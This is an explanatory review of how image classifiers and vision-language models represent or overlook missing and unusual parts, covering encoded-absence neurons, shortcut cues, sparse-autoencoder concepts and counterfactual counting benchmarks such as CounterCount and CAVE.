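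An independent test reduces this problem because all 75 of its photographs show patients, so recognising the patient database would not help. The classifiers received a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed features and false alarms. Compared with validation, scores fell by 0.01 to 0.16 for the disorders that the researchers list as familiar, and ranged from slightly higher to 0.35 lower for new disorders. Each new disorder had at most five patients, so these figures are too uncertain to show how much of the earlier performance came from the difference between collections. They suggest, however, that some of what the classifiers learned applies to faces with unfamiliar disorders.

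### Detectors of AI-generated faces

AI-generated faces usually have all their parts in the right places, so a detector of these faces looks for a different kind of abnormality. It might use faint traces left by the generator or something wrong with the face itself. Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* that their detector had learned to use problems with the face itself.

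Researchers trained a convolutional network on 30,000 LinkedIn profile photographs and 30,000 faces from six generators. It detected 98.0% of new faces from the same generators while wrongly flagging 0.5% of real photographs. Turning the test pictures upside down reduced detection to 77.7%, but mirroring them left to right made no difference. People also find upside-down faces harder to process, and the researchers took both results from the altered pictures as evidence that the network used the structure of the face.

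This comparison is informative, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The network still detected more than three quarters of the upside-down faces, which means that much of the information it used was still there after the faces were turned over. Upside-down photographs are also unfamiliar to a network trained on upright ones, whatever cue it uses.

The position of the face in the frame may explain part of the drop. StyleGAN places the eyes and mouth in nearly the same spots in every picture, and half of the artificial training faces came from versions of StyleGAN. Mirroring a picture leaves the eyes in nearly the same place, but turning it upside down moves them to the bottom. A network that relied on this alignment would show the difference the researchers found. Alignment can't be the whole explanation, because the faces from the other generators don't share it.

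The detector flagged none of the AI-generated pictures without faces, even when they came from generators used in training. Aniano Porcile and colleagues took this too as a sign that it had not learned a general trace of the generators. But they point out that all the AI-generated training pictures had faces, while some of the real ones did not. The network could therefore have learned the shortcut of treating any picture without a face as real. It might also have used generator traces, but only in pictures with a face.

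Their strongest evidence that the detector does not rely on the finest traces left by image generators is that a version trained on pictures reduced to 128 by 128 pixels still found 91.9% of the artificial faces. However, detection rates on unfamiliar generators ranged from 99.5% for one related to StyleGAN to 19.4% for Midjourney. If the detector had learned a flaw common to all artificial faces, it should have performed better across these generators.

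The generators in this study are now old. Researchers could test whether a current detector uses facial structure by repeating Nebioglu and colleagues' test on real faces, passing them through a generator's autoencoder without changing their content. If the detector flagged those faces, it would be reacting to the processing, because the faces would still have the structure of real people's faces.

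## How a network represents something absent

A classifier that outputs "missing" for a face without a left eye has to respond more strongly when something is not in the picture. Its neurons only add up numbers that come from what is in the picture, so it isn't obvious how a missing eye could increase any neuron's output. The same problem applies to labels such as "no beard". A probe shows only that information about the eye can be read from a layer, not how the network uses that information to output "missing".

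### A neuron for a missing eye

Hesse and colleagues call the solution an encoded absence: a neuron's activity rises because a concept is absent, and falls when someone puts that concept into the image. Let $C$ be 1 if the concept is in picture $x$ and 0 if it isn't. A neuron $z$ encodes the concept's absence if, with the rest of the picture unchanged,

$$z(x, C=1) < z(x, C=0)$$

The neuron needs a negative weight from another neuron that detects the concept. It also needs a positive input from somewhere else, to keep it active when the concept is gone. Suppose the engineer's missing-part classifier contains a face detector with response $F$, a left-eye detector with response $E$, and a later neuron that computes

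$$z = \max(0,\; F - E)$$

The table gives its output for some invented responses.

| Picture | $F$ | $E$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete face | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Left eye removed | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Left eye hidden by hair | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Nose removed | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off at 0.5 would sort the engineer's photographs correctly, apart from those with hair over the eye.

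According to Hesse and colleagues, the positive input can also be a fixed number built into the neuron. But if that number is 1, the neuron computes $\max(0,\; 1 - E)$, which gives 1.0 for the blank wall, so the network would signal a missing eye where there is no face. The engineer wouldn't notice, because all her photographs show faces.

The neuron gives the same output for a face without a nose as for a complete face. It is therefore an eye detector, which is relevant to the task but narrow.

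A slightly different neuron would be more general. Let $N$ be the response of a nose detector, 1.0 for every face with a nose, and consider

$$z' = \max(0,\; 2F - E - N)$$

This also gives 0.1 for a complete face and 1.0 for a face without a left eye, but 1.1 for a face without a nose. Every face in the engineer's training set has a nose, so the two neurons produce the same output on all 1,000 photographs. Training on her data therefore does not favor the more general one. This is an example, within a single neuron, of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

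Some neurons in the fruit fly work like this. They respond to rightward motion, and leftward motion suppresses them. An approaching predator grows in the fly's view, which produces motion in both directions, so the cells respond differently to it than to a simple movement to the right. Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand that does the same calculation, with a weight of 1 for one direction and −1 for the other.

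They also checked that training can produce such a neuron. They made 20,000 tiny pictures, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels, and half also had a green pixel. They then trained a two-layer network to detect whether a picture contained green. After training, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a neuron that detects red and blue and a negative weight from one that detects green. Training didn't always succeed on such a small network, so they report the best of five runs.

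The output for "green pixel" had also acquired a negative weight from the neuron for red and blue. It therefore encoded the absence of red pixels, although red pixels carried no information about the label. So finding an encoded absence in a network doesn't prove that the absence helps with the task.

### Why attribution maps leave out the missing part

Suppose the engineer makes an attribution map to find out why her network labelled a face "missing". A simple method multiplies each input by its weight. With the left eye removed, the face detector contributes $1 \times 1.0 = 1.0$ to the neuron and the eye detector contributes $-1 \times 0 = 0$. The map highlights the rest of the face and shows nothing where the eye should be. She might conclude that the network ignores that area, even though the output depends on it.

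Hesse and colleagues suggest computing the map for the same output on pictures from other classes, which they call non-target attribution. Here the engineer would compute the map for "missing" on a complete face. The face detector still contributes 1.0, but the eye detector now contributes −0.9, so the map shows the eye as evidence against "missing". The map needs to include the sign of each contribution. Many methods show only the size, which would make the eye look like evidence in favour.

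A researcher might be able to use maps of complete faces to tell a narrow rule from a more general one without editing any noses. The left eye would be the only negative area for the neuron $z$, while the nose would also be negative for $z'$. A network that detects traces of editing would show no particular negative area at the eye.

Real maps are much less clear than this, and Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative value doesn't guarantee an encoded absence. In one check on ImageNet, the average negative attribution was 178 on pictures containing patches that strongly suppressed a neuron, compared with 112 on pictures chosen at random. So the engineer should average over many faces and change the eye or nose itself before drawing a conclusion.

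Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, described a related problem for brain scans. Tools that explain a classifier's output usually rank pixels by importance and build the explanation from the highest-ranked ones. If the output is "no tumour", there is no obvious ranking, because a tumour could be anywhere in the brain and every pixel matters equally. They concluded that none of the existing tools could explain an absence.

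An alternative is to look for a small set of pixels that is enough, with high probability, to determine the network's answer. The set must also include pixels that could be changed, perhaps along with others, to reverse that answer. For "no tumour", the set would have to cover all the places where a tumour is likely to appear.

Knowing the minimum size of a tumour reduces the set of pixels needed to rule one out. Suppose a scan has 100 by 100 pixels and every tumour fills a block of at least 12 by 12. If the pixels in a grid spaced 10 apart are all healthy, the scan contains no tumour, because any such block would include at least one of them. The grid uses only 100 of the 10,000 pixels.

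A missing left eye should be easier to explain than a missing tumour, but only to someone who knows where left eyes belong, because the explanation then has to cover just one place. The classifier may not contain that information, because the detector $E$ could be responding to an eye anywhere in the picture.

Feature visualisation has the same weakness as attribution maps. It searches for the image, or part of an image, that makes a neuron most active. For the engineer's neuron, the result would be a face without a left eye, and a person looking at it might well not realise that the missing eye is the important part. Hesse and colleagues therefore also search for the input that makes the neuron least active. This search has to use the value before negative numbers are set to zero, because otherwise a blank wall and an eye would both give 0. $F - E$ is lowest, at −0.9, for an eye without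 a face, so the result would show the eye directly.

Another common method is to find the smallest swap between two pictures that changes the label. On the green-pixel network, this correctly picked out the green pixel but didn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence, or both.

### Suppressing neurons in ImageNet classifiers

Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary classifiers encode absences, using three networks trained on ImageNet: the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each neuron in a late layer, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random, one of the patches that activated the neuron most, or one of the patches that activated it least. The table gives the average activity over all neurons.

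| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In all three networks, the least activating patches lowered activity more than random patches did. Random patches also disturb the picture and leave similarly abrupt edges, so the extra drop must come from what the least activating patches show. The three networks' values are on different scales, and the transformer's come from the least active position in each picture instead of an average over positions.

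All 512 neurons in VGG19 were affected, as were 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that image classifiers systematically encode absences.

These counts are less striking than they look, because the researchers chose each patch for how weakly the neuron responded to it, and almost any neuron responds to some things less than to others. Their definition also doesn't require the suppressing patches to share anything a person would recognise.

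The measured drop may also overstate the effect on the output. Some of the averages in the convolutional networks are below zero, so they must have been taken before the step that sets negative values to zero. In VGG19, that step works on each position separately, so a strongly negative value in the corner becomes zero and can't cancel the neuron's response to the object in the middle.

In a second experiment, Hesse and colleagues took pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and found the neuron that contributed most to each label. They then pasted that neuron's eight least activating patches along the picture's border. This changed the label in 84% of the pictures, compared with 8% for random patches.

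Most of that effect probably isn't suppression. A patch that suppresses a "Border Collie" neuron may show another dog, and so provide positive evidence for a different label. When the researchers allowed the patches to lower neurons' activity but never to raise it, the label changed in 8.2% of pictures, compared with 3.5% for random patches. That is better evidence that absences influence ImageNet predictions, but the influence is modest. (Only one neuron's patches were used per picture, so it could be larger in total.)

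The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For example, one neuron that supported "Border Collie" was least active on parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The researchers hand-picked three of the eight patches for each published example, which they acknowledge makes the neurons look more consistent than they are.

The neuron encodes the absence of a Leonberger's features, which a Border Collie isn't supposed to have. A missing eye is a different kind of absence, because a face is supposed to have that eye. Encoding either one takes the same arithmetic, but the ImageNet results show only that networks use it to rule out rival classes. They don't show that any of these networks contains the information that a face, or a dog, should have two eyes.

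Hesse and colleagues also discuss the difficulty of applying their definition to photographs. It compares two pictures that differ only in one concept, but removing an object from a photograph means putting something else in its place. They checked how much this matters on data they had generated themselves, comparing a pasted patch with the same concept inserted by the original procedure. In the green-pixel network, both lowered the output from 0.22 to −0.11. In a network for skin lesions, the output fell from −0.06 to −0.73 with the original procedure and to −0.98 with the pasted patch. Pasting is therefore a reasonable but inexact approximation.

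### When the absence is the shortcut

The skin-lesion network comes from an experiment on ISIC, a collection of photographs that doctors use to study skin cancer. Many of its pictures of benign lesions show a coloured patch beside the lesion, and classifiers can learn to use the patch as a cue. Hesse and colleagues made this cue perfectly reliable by adding an artificial coloured patch to every benign training picture and to none of the malignant ones.

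They trained the network in three ways. One used no correction. The others added a penalty based on attribution, which is an established method for discouraging a network from using a known cue. Let $a_b$ be the average size of the attribution inside the coloured patch for the output "benign", and $a_m$ the same for "malignant". If $L$ is the ordinary training error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, the two corrected versions minimise

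$$L + 2\lambda a_b \qquad \text{and} \qquad L + \lambda\,(a_b + a_m)$$

The usual penalty, on the left, discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The version on the right also discourages it from using the patch's absence as evidence for "malignant". The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on test pictures split equally between benign and malignant lesions.

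| Training | Patch on benign lesions (%) | No patches (%) | Patch on malignant lesions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99 | 51 | 2 |
| Penalty on presence | 92 | 77 | 41 |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 89 | 81 | 59 |

Without a correction, the network relied almost entirely on the patch. The usual penalty raised accuracy on pictures without patches from 51% to 77%. But when the patches were on the malignant lesions instead, the network classified only 17% of those lesions correctly. The patch had largely stopped affecting the "benign" output, but it still suppressed the "malignant" one. Penalising the patch's effect on both outputs raised accuracy on these malignant lesions to 43%.

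A network trained without any coloured patches also scored 81% on pictures that had none. The fully corrected network matched this score, so Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias. The last column of the table suggests that some bias remained, because the corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% with one. Part of that loss might occur in any network, since the patch adds something unusual to the picture. The network trained without patches would be the right comparison, but the paper doesn't give its accuracy on pictures where malignant lesions have patches.

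The effect is easy to miss when the cue is weaker. When only half of the training samples carried the bias, all three versions scored 82% or 83% on pictures without patches, but 41%, 46% and 64% with patches on the malignant lesions. The difference between the versions therefore appeared only when the test pictures paired the cue with the wrong label.

The engineer could run into the same problem with blur. In her data, blur correlates with "missing", so the output for "complete" may rise partly because there is no blur. If she corrects only the output for "missing", a complete face with a blurred cheek might still be misclassified, because the blur would lower the output for "complete". She would see this with her edit controls but not in a test on unedited photographs.

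She would also have to know what the cue is and where it appears in each photograph, since the penalty applies to a marked area. Hesse and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using pictures without the bias, which she may not have. Calculating attribution for both outputs also roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

### Concepts that are active everywhere but on the object

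Most of these methods look at one neuron at a time, which works best if each neuron represents one thing. Hesse and colleagues note that a network can instead spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. Researchers often deal with this by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a mixture of a few patterns from a very long list. Each pattern spans many neurons, and many of the patterns correspond to something recognisable, so researchers call them concepts.

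Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used this method on DINOv2, the vision transformer that did fairly well on the visual anagrams. They ran about 1.4 million ImageNet pictures through it and obtained a list of 32,000 concepts. They then calculated which concepts contributed most to recognising each ImageNet class.

For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three concepts was what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. In a picture of a rabbit, this concept is active in the patches around the rabbit but not in those that show it. If the rabbit is removed from the picture, the concept is no longer active in any patch. Fel and colleagues describe this as a learned negation, meaning roughly that there is a rabbit in the picture but not in this patch.

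The arithmetic could be the same as in the missing-eye neuron. Let $R$ be 1 if there is a rabbit anywhere in the picture and $r_p$ be 1 if patch $p$ shows it. Then

$$e_p = \max(0,\; R - r_p)$$

is 1 in the background, 0 on the rabbit and 0 everywhere in a picture without one. This is only a simple model of the behaviour, not a mechanism that anyone has traced inside DINOv2.

An "Elsewhere" concept is nevertheless the opposite of a detector for missing parts, because it indicates that an object is somewhere else in the image. Removing an eye from a face makes the missing-eye neuron more active, but if DINOv2 had an "Elsewhere" concept for eyes, removing the only visible eye would switch it off.

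A neuron can be inactive where a concept appears without being suppressed by it, and this difference is easy to miss in pictures of a network's activity. In 2020, Mu and Andreas proposed a way of labelling neurons that can produce descriptions such as "not water", based on where in a picture a neuron is active. Hesse and colleagues tested these descriptions in VGG19 by pasting in the concept that the neuron was supposed to exclude. Average activity was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 with a random patch, so the concept itself evidently was not suppressing the neurons.

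"Elsewhere" concepts can also make a classifier look as if it relies on a shortcut when it doesn't. A map of where such a concept is active would highlight the grass around a rabbit, just as it would for a network that had learned to recognise rabbits by grass. To find out what the concept depends on, Fel and colleagues covered random parts of each picture 8,000 times and recorded how the concept's activity changed. Covering the animal reduced the activity most, even though the concept was active in the background.

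Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading information in this way makes recognition more robust, for example when something covers part of the object. This is plausible because the classifier they studied averages over all patches, but they didn't test it separately. The evidence for the concepts themselves is mainly examples, so it is unclear how many classes have such a concept.

### One eye concept for drawings, code and prose

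The missing-eye neuron is only as general as the detectors that feed it. It won't work on cartoons if $F$ and $E$ respond only to photographs, but if they respond to faces and eyes in any medium, the same two weights will work for cartoons too, without further training.

Some image models contain concepts that carry over between media. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one in CLIP that is active for crashed planes, photographs of car accidents and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, the same pictures activated several simpler concepts, such as one for crumpled metal in photographs, but no single concept covered them all. The paper suggests that CLIP learned from captions to group scenes that look different but mean the same thing.

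Captions may also link pictures to writing. In SigLIP, another model trained on captioned pictures, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a concept that is active for both the shape of a star and the printed word "star", sometimes even for only some of its letters. Researchers picked these examples from thousands of concepts, so the examples show that such generality is possible, but not that it is common.

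The most detailed evidence about parts of faces comes from language models. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied Claude models at Anthropic, which develops them. They gave the models faces as ASCII art, which builds a picture from keyboard characters, and as SVG, a code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes with their sizes and positions. They removed any comments that might have identified the face or its parts.

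In Haiku 3.5, one concept was active on the eyes of the ASCII face, on the circles that formed the eyes in SVG, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. The larger Sonnet 4.5 also had concepts for mouths and noses that were active in both ASCII and SVG drawings. These concepts are much more general than an eye detector trained on photographs needs to be.

They also depended on the rest of the face. An @ sign alone didn't activate the eye concept, but two did when they followed a few characters suggesting the top of a head. In SVG, a small circle activated the concept only when it came after a larger circle representing the face. The parts-only model, which adds up detectors without regard to their surroundings, wouldn't behave like this.

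But the effect of the surroundings depended partly on the order in which they appeared in the code. In an SVG dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose concept was active. When the researchers moved the nose code after the eye code, a nose concept became active. The order of the code doesn't change the finished drawing if the shapes don't overlap. So the result shows that the model uses context, but not that it accurately represents where a nose should be.

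Tarng and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect what the model produces by changing the concepts' strength while Sonnet 4.5 drew a new face in SVG. Lowering a "smile" concept produced a frown, and lowering it about half as much produced a straight mouth. Raising a "cat" concept added ears and whiskers. They had found these concepts in ordinary sentences about smiles and cats, so something the model had learned from prose also shaped its drawings. The most effective concepts were linked to writing a particular word next, and these are not necessarily the ones involved in recognising a part.

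Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting. The work also concerns models that read text. A network that sorts photographs has different inputs and a different training task, and it may have nothing comparable.

None of their experiments removed a part to see whether a concept for its absence became active. The closest they came was moving the curves that draw the dog's mouth and tail to other places in the code, away from the eyes. The mouth concept remained active, but most strongly on the dog's red collar, which has roughly the shape and colour of a mouth.

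## Vision-language models that overlook unusual parts

Instead of training a classifier, the engineer could ask a vision-language model a question about each photograph, such as "How many eyes does this person have?" The model never trained on her 500 edited photographs, so it can't have learned to link her edit traces to the label "missing". It also has far more general knowledge than her small network, including the fact that people have two eyes, but that knowledge can lead to the wrong answer when a face is missing an eye.

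### From a picture to a reply

A typical vision-language model joins an image encoder, often CLIP or SigLIP, to a language model. The encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a small network called the projection converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted patches along with the question and generates the reply piece by piece, calculating the probability of every possible next piece at each step.

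Much of what the language model has learned comes from text, which contains plenty of information about body parts, such as how many legs chickens have. So it can find the number of eyes either by using the patches that show them or by recognising a face and recalling that faces have two. Both methods give "two" on normal photographs, so a high score on them doesn't show which one the model used.

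Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence, shows how the two sources could combine. It is only an idealisation, because no one programs this calculation into the model. Suppose one face in 1,000 has one eye. If the visual evidence favours "one" by 100 to 1, "two" is still about ten times as probable. If the evidence favours "one" by 10,000 to 1, "one" is about ten times as probable. The model can therefore wrongly answer "two" either because it extracted only weak evidence from the picture or because it gave strong evidence too little weight.

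### Five-legged mammals and three-legged birds

Vo and colleagues tested this conflict with counterfactual images, which differ from a normal image in one chosen way. They had o4-mini list 100 well-known animal species, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each animal from the side and add one leg, with four attempts per animal. They checked the results by hand and kept 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. They altered car and shoe logos in a similar way, and used code to make the flags, boards and other abstract pictures.

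Image generators tend to draw the familiar version too. When the researchers asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, Gemini often drew four. This may help explain why *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* could use so few of its pictures with altered leg counts but kept 89% of those with an altered colour. However, some pictures were rejected only because they were ambiguous or of poor quality.

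Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which were leading models in early 2025. The table shows the five models' average accuracy and how often they gave the usual answer for the subject.

| Subject | Correct (%) | Usual answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 |
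| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| Mean | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The mean of 17.05% slightly understates the problem, because the optical illusions had yes-or-no questions and half of their pictures were unaltered. Without them, the mean is about 11%. But some of the boards would be hard to count anyway. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and an altered one has 18 or 20. The animals are the most relevant case for the engineer, since they have few legs and the extra one is easy to see.

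As a check that the alterations were visible, 78 people looked at animals from the same set. When they saw an altered animal for a fifth of a second, they counted its legs correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. When they saw it for two seconds, these figures were 94% and 5%. People apparently also rely on the usual answer when they have little visual evidence, but they rarely do so when they have time to look properly.

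When the researchers removed the background, the models' mean accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. The background may have prompted the usual answers by making the subject easier to recognise. Removing it also leaves fewer things to look at, which might help a model to count legs or stripes regardless of what it expects.

Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by just 1.9 points. Among later models, Grok-4 averaged 17.7% and GPT-5 averaged 30.7%. Much of GPT-5's lead came from chess pieces, where it scored 85%, compared with 4.8% on animals.

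### Sixteen newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of subjects. It used 554 pairs of AI-generated pictures covering 379 subjects, from rabbits to airplanes. In each pair, one picture is normal and the other shows the subject with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most of the numbers are small, so counting itself should be easy. For the main results, models chose from four possible numbers.

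The 16 models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and 14 open-weight models: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8, three of Gemma 3 and three of Gemma 4. On average, they were right for 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on majority votes among 25 people per picture. A single person would probably score somewhat lower, but this can hardly explain the 48-point gap on the altered pictures.

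Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, which is reputed to be a much weaker model, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. A ranking based on normal pictures would therefore have misled an engineer choosing a model for unusual faces.

For altered pictures, the models gave the usual number 39.1% of the time, another wrong number 11.4% of the time, and the correct number the remaining 49.5%. A rough calculation shows how a model could score well on normal pictures even if it often recalled the usual number instead of counting. Suppose a model recalls the usual number for 39.1% of all pictures and counts in the other 60.9%. To be right on 49.5% of altered pictures, it has to be correct about 81% of the time when it counts. On normal pictures, the recalled answers are also correct, so its accuracy would be 39.1% + 49.5%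 = 88.6%, not far from the 91.6% that the researchers observed.

The models did much better on CounterCount than earlier models did on animals with an extra leg. Part of this may be progress, but some of CounterCount's changes are also easier to notice, such as a giraffe with five heads. Giving the models four numbers to choose from seems to have helped little, because accuracy on altered pictures was still 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

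Missing parts were harder for the models than extra ones. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. An extra ear has its own image patches, which the language model can use directly, but to notice a missing ear the model has to compare what is there with what should be there. The result fits what Guo and colleagues found when they removed essential parts from objects, and it suggests that the engineer's question about a missing eye is one of the harder ones.

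### Missed evidence or outweighed evidence

If the encoder misses the odd part, the language model can use only its general knowledge, and engineers would need a better encoder. If the encoder captures the part, the language model could have answered correctly but gave more weight to what is usual, and engineers would need a better way of using the encoder.

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the evidence is at least partly available but outweighed. They looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each patch or word contributes to the next piece of a language model's reply. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the patches showing the relevant parts received 35% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. In Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 20%. This is only a correlation. The relevant part may be less distinct in some pictures, which could both reduce the attention it receives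 and make it harder to count.

They therefore intervened. Let $z$ be the raw attention score of a patch, before the model converts all the scores into shares. For patches in the region that matters, they replaced it with

$$\tilde z = z + \log \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ was 2 or 3. Shares are proportional to $e^{z}$, so this multiplies the patch's weight by $\alpha$ before the shares are worked out again. If the eye region had 2% of the attention and $\alpha$ is 3, its share becomes $6/(6+98)$, or about 5.8%. In some versions, they also blocked attention to the rest of the picture. They applied the change only to the 5% to 10% of attention units that already focused most on the marked region.

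Across the 14 public models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.3 points, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.0 points. The intervention adds no new information, so the patches must already have contained enough evidence for the extra correct answers. But the gain in accuracy is only about 8% of the gap between normal and altered pictures. It is also an optimistic figure, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. The result shows that models sometimes override good evidence, but not how often.

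Other changes had effects of similar size. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted and warning the models that some pictures were digitally altered each raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised it by 3.8 points. The gain from blurring is the most informative, because blurring removes information from the picture, mainly the information needed to recognise the subject.

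For more direct evidence about the encoder, Vo and colleagues trained probes to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using the internal activity of LLaVA-OneVision. This small model combines a SigLIP encoder with a language model.

| Where the information comes from | Mammals, 4 or 5 legs (%) | Drawings, 4 or 5 rectangles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe after the projection | 91.2 | 98.4 |
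| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answers | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged mammals, although a probe could usually distinguish them from four-legged ones, even in the last layer of the language model. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides it. If so, the model stores the information but doesn't use it, as happened in some of the networks trained with a planted cue.

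However, this probe may have the same weakness as the engineer's classifier. If Vo and colleagues followed their usual procedure, Gemini drew the four-legged mammals directly and made the five-legged ones by editing such drawings. A probe trained on several thousand of these pictures could then succeed by detecting traces of the editing. The probe was still 96% accurate when the pictures were cropped to the legs, but the cropped pictures could contain those traces too. An edit control, in which Gemini redraws a leg without adding one, would show whether the probe detects the extra leg or the editing.

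The drawings of rectangles came from code, so they avoid that problem. General knowledge provides no reason to expect four rectangles rather than five, yet the model was right only 65.5% of the time. It was failing to turn available information into a correct number even without general knowledge to bias its answers.

A result for o4-mini also suggests that the model failed to register the right number of legs. Vo and colleagues gave it two labelled examples, one normal animal and one with an extra leg, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number dropped to 13%, but accuracy rose to only 8%, and nearly 79% of the answers were some other wrong number. If the model had registered the right number but its expectations had outweighed it, accuracy should have risen steeply. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, which fits that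 explanation better.

The size of the altered part may also matter. The five original models got 18% of the altered shoe logos right but only 0.4% of the car logos, which are much smaller in the picture. This suggests that the models lose some evidence early in processing. But tripling the resolution of all the pictures raised overall accuracy by less than 3 points, so a lack of fine detail is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

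An earlier study, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that the language model discards information. It used the disputed pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and found that encoders kept information about both while the language model tended to suppress one. One model gave shape-based answers between 49% and 72% of the time, depending on how the instructions were worded. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024 on a different conflict, between two visual cues, so it shows only that such suppression can happen.

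Both explanations probably apply, to degrees that vary with the model and the picture. The evidence that models override the visual details they have captured is stronger for newer models, but none of it explains most of the errors.

### Anomalies in real photographs

All the altered pictures so far came from generators or code, and all the questions pointed to the part that mattered. Someone who sees an unusual face in ordinary life has no such help. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this situation with 361 real photographs and screenshots from Reddit forums for things that are confusing, irritating or unsafe. Of these, 309 contained at least one anomaly and 52 were normal. The researchers asked eight models to describe any anomalies in each picture.

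They scored the descriptions with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of reported anomalies that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real anomalies that the model reports:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, if a set of pictures contains eight anomalies and a model reports ten, five of them real, its precision is 50%, its recall is 62.5% and its F1 is about 56%. GPT-4o achieved a similar F1 of 57%, the best in the study, with a prompt that took it through several steps. With a simple prompt, the eight models averaged 37%.

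The models did far better when the researchers described the anomaly and asked why it was anomalous, giving acceptable explanations about 85% of the time. So they usually had the relevant knowledge, but often failed to apply it when they had to find the anomaly themselves. The two percentages measure different things, so they are not directly comparable, and a good explanation may not require the picture. Someone who hears that a staircase ends at a wall can explain what is wrong without seeing it. GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own, although it agreed with human judgements on about 90% of a small sample.

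Some errors were the opposite of those in the counting tests. In one photograph, GPT-4o reported a missing chair although every place had one. A model asked about a familiar object may report a part that is absent, but if told to look for anomalies, it may also say a part is missing when it is there. The engineer would therefore need to include complete faces in her test too, especially if her prompt suggests that something might be wrong.

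All eight models are now old, but newer work also finds that the kind of anomaly matters. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that models were fairly accurate when an object clashed with its surroundings, but less accurate when an object had an odd attribute or the wrong proportions. It suggests that models can detect a clash by relying on which things usually occur together. A missing eye is harder to detect this way because the other parts of the face still occur together as usual.

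### Knowledge as a shortcut

Recognising the subject and recalling its usual number of parts is a shortcut by the same definition as the engineer's blur rule. Pumas have four legs in almost every picture, so identifying the animal as a puma usually gives the correct count. If a fifth leg is added, the animal is still a puma, so the rule still gives four when the correct answer is five.

Relying on the link between faces and two eyes differs from relying on blur because that link is real and useful. The engineer could remove the link between blur and missing eyes by collecting better photographs, but removing the link between faces and two eyes would teach the model something false. Of the four possibilities for her classifier, this is the one in which the model knows what faces contain but misuses that knowledge.

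A model's knowledge and its use of visual evidence can therefore improve independently. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, larger versions of two public models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, did so 53% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 72 billion. In CounterCount, however, larger models in most of the newer families were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the usual answer less often, with Gemma 3 as the exception. So extra knowledge doesn't have to increase the bias if training also improves how the model uses the picture.

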